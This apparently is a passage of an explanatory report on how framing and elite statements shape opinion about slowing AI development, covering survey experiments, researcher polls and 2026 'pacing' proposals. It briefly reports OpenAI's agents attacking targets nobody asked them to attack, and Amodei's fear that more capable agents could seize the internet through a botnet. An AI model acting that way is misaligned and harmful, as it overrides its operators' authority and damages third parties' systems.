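The guide also draws on three survey experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults. It reports effects on how well people understood AI and its biases, the largest of which was a change of about 7 per cent compared with the control group. One survey also asked about halting AI at existing companies until an independent ethical assessment was complete and all concerns had been dealt with, but the FrameWorks Institute does not report how the messages affected the answers.

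### When people hear both sides

Outside experiments, people may read both that AI could cure cancer and that it could kill everyone. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the effects of competing arguments in experiments published in 2007, on subjects such as limits to urban growth. They found that opposing messages still influenced people, though competition changed how much. Equally strong arguments tended to cancel out, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. A campaign to accelerate AI could therefore lose ground to opponents with stronger arguments, even if it spent more.

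The balanced statement about AI and automation raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points. If the effects of the optimistic and pessimistic arguments had averaged out, the rise would have been about 2 points. The pessimistic arguments may have carried more weight, but with groups of about 2,700 people, a 2-point gap could be chance. The balanced statement also promised to promote AI and protect workers, so people may have been responding to those promises.

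The statements most affected people who disagreed with them. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues conclude that political messages about AI may bring people's views closer together. A speech for or against a pause might likewise moderate opponents' views more than it strengthens supporters' views, at least while AI is not a partisan issue.

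### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. The groups no longer differed measurably in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or which policies they preferred. With about 750 people per group, the follow-up would probably have detected the original effects if they had lasted in full, but it could easily have missed effects half as large. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had also given people other political news to think about.

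In later experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman found that when people received opposing messages days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But those who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick to it. If this applies to AI, the last advertisement before a referendum on a pause could influence voters more than a better one shown a month earlier, particularly voters who had paid little attention.

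The effects of new information may last longer than those of a change of emphasis. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research that found this, and they classify their own statements as emphasis. A voter who learns that a pause could delay a drug might remember it, while one who already knew and was only reminded might soon return to her earlier view.

These experiments may overstate the effect of a single article or speech, because participants had to pay attention. For example, they had to answer questions about the invented politician's statement correctly before they could continue, whereas most people can ignore a politician's statement in everyday life. On the other hand, a real campaign can repeat its message for months, and an effect that fades after one reading may last if people keep hearing the argument.

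### Testing the claim that delay costs lives

These experiments don't test the act–omission framing, because the competing texts describe different outcomes. A proper test would keep the expected number of deaths the same, as the proposed pair of questions about a vote in Congress does.

Researchers can vary one feature of a policy while holding others fixed. In the experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people compare pairs of proposed AI regulations that vary at random in whether they aim to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms develop them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. Researchers could vary the default in the same way.

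Testing the slogans themselves would take a different experiment. Everyone would first read the estimates from the questions about Congress, which make the expected deaths from continuing and from pausing equal. The researchers would then divide them at random into four groups:

- **Building as the harmful act:** "Companies that keep building will kill people. A pause would only leave a disease untreated for another year."
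- **Pausing as the harmful act:** "A pause will kill patients. Letting companies continue would only leave a risk in place."
- **Both descriptions:** participants would read the two messages in random order.
- **Neither description:** participants would see only the estimates.

All four groups would then say whether they supported the pause, and answer again two months later. A difference between the first two groups would come from the descriptions, since everyone would have the same estimates. The third group would show whether the descriptions cancel out when people read both, and the second survey would show whether any effect lasted.

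## What researchers, company leaders and governments say and do

Unlike participants in survey experiments, AI researchers, company leaders and officials have some power over the pace of AI, so what they do can support or contradict what they say about it.

### The speed that researchers prefer

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the 675 answers. AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows both surveys alongside AP-NORC's poll of the American public.

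| Who answered | Slower | Current speed | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 35%, including 5% "much slower" | 27% | 38% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 34%, including 9% "much slower" | 29% | 34% |
| American adults, September 2026 | 64% said AI was developing too fast | 27% said about right | 8% said too slowly |

The researchers split almost evenly both times. The four-point fall in support for faster progress could be due to chance. The rise in "much slower" answers is probably real if at least a few hundred people answered the second time.

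AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the worry about falling behind a rival, which is the most common reason for refusing to slow down. The question also doesn't mention a government forbidding development or a company stopping it, so it doesn't present the change as anyone's action or inaction. A researcher could feel most hopeful about slower progress and still oppose every law that might bring it about.

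Many researchers see a serious risk from AI but don't want to slow it down. In the later survey, 51 per cent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10 per cent or more, and 34 per cent wanted slower progress. If similar groups of people answered both questions, at least one researcher in six saw that much risk and did not want AI to slow down. These views can be consistent, because in Bostrom's models someone who values the benefits highly enough should accept a risk of that size. Researchers may also prefer to reduce the risk in another way, since 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

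Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited to the later survey replied. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. The answers also predate the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI slowed down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). A sample that small can be off by nine or ten points, so the result doesn't show that the attack changed researchers' minds.

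### Elite and popular opinion

In 2023, an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,001 American voters found that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the results "appear to show a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", as Vox reported. The poll sampled only voters, so Clark was relying on his own impression of elite opinion, but AI Impacts' survey later that year supported his claim.

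Researchers and the public differ most in how many want AI development to go faster. About a third of researchers wanted this in 2024, while 8 per cent of the public said in 2026 that the pace was too slow. Some of this gap comes from the questions, because AP-NORC asked the public about the present pace in the United States and AI Impacts asked researchers about their hopes for the whole world.

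Different expectations could explain much of the rest. Portfolio cites a 2025 survey by Pew Research Center in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. People who expect large benefits also expect to lose more from a delay, so they can disagree with the public about speed even if both describe the choice in the same way.

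Elites also disagree about how soon AI could cause a disaster. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him but notes that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them to be a few years away.

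### How AI professionals assign responsibility

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied the frames people use to make sense of AI, which in sociology means shared ways of interpreting a subject. They analysed about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts, and interviewed 44 people who worked with AI, 13 of them in both 2021 and 2023. They concluded that whether to slow down or speed up development is central to the moral debate about AI.

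The interviews suggest why many professionals might see continued development as the default. When the researchers asked about trade-offs, participants consistently said that other people or institutions should make them. Marco, who held a senior position in AI policy, described his role as telling others that "you're going to have to make a choice". Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, said that people build systems out of "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody is accountable for the whole.

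If nobody in particular seems to be building AI, its progress can look like something that happens by itself, and only the person who stops it seems to act. Some participants rejected this view. Manish, a developer, told his peers that they could not blame harmful results on their data. Erik turned down a government contract to automate university scholarship decisions because he thought the project was a bad idea, though it would have made his company money.

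Anthis and colleagues recruited participants through professional events on LinkedIn, and those who agreed to take part were probably more senior than most people in the field. The interviews therefore can't show how common each view is. They also ended in 2023, three years before company leaders began calling for a slowdown.

The study also describes how an industry can change a debate by renaming its subject. In the decades after the Second World War, Americans discussed recycling as "resource recovery", a term that largely equated it with burning rubbish. The recycling industry promoted the phrase "resource recovery and recycling", which made the advantages of recycling easier to see. AI leaders made a comparable change in 2026, when they began to discuss "pacing" instead of a "pause".

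### From "pause" to "pacing"

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July 2026, says that society "may need the option to buy time", according to the text thezvi reproduces. It treats accelerating progress as the default unless somebody creates the tools to control it. It asks the US government to act, and the signatories promise nothing about their own work.

Some of these employees have a lot of influence over their companies' speed. The signatories Willison names on his blog include Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. By asking the government for help, they present themselves as unable to slow down because of competition.

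In September, Amodei gave the companies a more active role, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also argued that if developers slowed down together, they would gain time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage or the American lead.

Sam Altman had told *The Atlantic* that people in liberal democracies should "cheer on the success of OpenAI" instead of authoritarian governments, Vox reported in 2023. But on 12 September 2026, he replied to Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". The next day he added that companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The two men agreed about the slowdown but differed over who had to act first, since Amodei had argued that some kinds of cooperation would need government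 support.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed outside evaluators but said that "we also need to accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". Both are possible if companies build stronger models more slowly while hospitals and schools adopt existing ones faster. His answer separates the speed of research from the speed at which people receive its benefits, which opponents of a pause often treat as the same thing.

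Politicians have described the AI race in opposite ways. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies that slowing down means losing. Senator Bernie Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

| Speaker in 2026 | What happens if nobody intervenes | Who should act | What they should do |
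|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the employees' letter | AI progress keeps accelerating | The US government, with other countries | Develop the tools for a slowdown |
| Amodei | AI improves faster than companies can make it safe | Companies, then governments | Slow down and admit outside evaluators |
| Altman | Companies work without shared safety standards | Companies, without waiting for laws | Agree on standards and admit evaluators |
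| Trump | The race continues | The United States | Win it |
| Sanders | Companies drive over a cliff | Congress | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |

All five positions treat continued development as the default. Even Sanders, who accuses the companies of racing, needs Congress to step in.

### Laws that would change the default

Some of the legislation that politicians and company leaders now propose would make waiting the default, so a company would have to wait even if no official acted. In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on much more capable new models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use such a model during that time to develop the next generation, except for safety work.

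He also wants regulators to have the power to block a launch or training run that poses an unacceptable risk. Under that rule, a company can go ahead unless an official acts. The accountable participants in Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment put off the decision. An official who did the same would leave the waiting period in force but let a dangerous launch go ahead.

The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September goes further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. If Congress passed the bill and then failed to agree on those regulations, the pause would continue. The objection that a temporary pause could become permanent is therefore stronger against this bill than against Amodei's waiting period, which ends unless an agency extends it.

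Amodei's proposals drew criticism from both sides. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in them would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

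### When one company's pause looks harmful

Amodei gave three reasons in November for rejecting a pause. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that powerful AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that companies can build it safely, "we would stop".

Amodei also argues that Anthropic should keep building because it can influence other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". Other companies would still build AI if Anthropic stopped, but by continuing, Anthropic can show that responsible practices are compatible with success. Amodei says he asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies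 then almost always take more interest in the practice.

One developer's pause can look like a harmful choice if its rivals would carry on and the industry would lose a company that was making them more careful. This argument uses a baseline in which one developer does nothing, which is a weakness because several companies could each think they are the careful one and all justify continuing.

Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence, it pushes its rivals to race too. He also thinks Anthropic could set a good example from second place. If so, it could slow down somewhat and keep most of its influence. Only a complete stop would have the downside Amodei describes.

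Under Amodei's promise to stop, Anthropic will continue until its own leaders conclude that safe development is impossible. This also puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping, whereas the 2023 letter put it on developers.

### Pauses, delays and releases

After the July attack, OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks. It released the model to a limited group of users on 3 September. Six days later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The release did not contradict him, since "much longer" allows for some more scaling without specifying how much time is left.

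By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further and postponed pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, from November to January. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. When a new model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants a waiting period from Congress that is four to six times as long. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and described the company's measures as experiments that might not be permanent, according to Diario TI.

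Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His decision shows that a company can slow down a little on its own despite competition, but not that it could delay for a year and remain competitive.

The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic now works. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones, they reported on 5 November that its development pace, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice what it had been in previous years. If that is right, Anthropic could lose six weeks of a year and still make as much progress in the other 46 as it once made in 92. Outsiders cannot check the figure properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered a trade secret.

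Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed in September that AI development should slow down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases alone don't prove that Hassabis was insincere, because Google may have trained the models before September, and Dario Amodei's version of pacing lets companies continue to train and release models.

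Lobbying is better evidence than public statements of what a company wants the default to be. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

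Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong safety laws. To test this prediction, he suggests that legislators write the bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. Common Dreams quotes Bullock as saying that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions".

The US government's words and conduct also differ. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, but his government had already restricted two companies' models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar to those of Anthropic's models. These restrictions limited who could use the models but did not stop the companies from training better ones.

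### What changed leaders' minds

Amodei and Altman are both more willing to slow AI down than they were in 2023. Amodei's change doesn't seem to come from framing the choice differently. He still writes that failing to build AI deprives people of its benefits, and he still rejects a pause.

Amodei gave his reasons in his September essay. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is sincere, he learned something new about the risk, which is different from a framing effect.

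Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company could benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. But Altman, whose company was behind according to Karpf, could benefit from rules that slow the leader. Commercial interest is difficult to test as an explanation because it fits companies in both positions.

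Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the delay sets back only Anthropic. A subtler version is still possible, because the delay could also be good for business. Amodei says that responsible practices attract employees and sometimes customers.

The companies may also have expected regulation. Officials had restricted their models shortly before the employees' letter, and Fortune suggests that the signatories may have chosen cautious language for that reason. A company that expects new rules has an incentive to propose ones it can accept. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that Amodei's proposals would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

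Rivalry with China may have become less of an obstacle to a slowdown. Alberto argues that China is too far behind for the United States to lose its lead by slowing down. If company leaders agree, they now risk less by supporting a slowdown. Trump draws the opposite conclusion about China, so the size of the lead can't explain everyone's position.

These explanations are hard to separate because officials restricted the models, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, Anthropic prepared to sell shares, and AI began to speed up its own development, all within a few months. Any of these events could have influenced the July letter or the September essay, and several probably did.

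The new word "pacing" may also have helped, because it allowed leaders who had dismissed a pause in 2023 to support a slowdown without saying that the earlier campaigners had been right. But the proposal changed too, since pacing lets training continue. To test whether the word itself mattered, a researcher would have to offer company leaders the same policy under both names.
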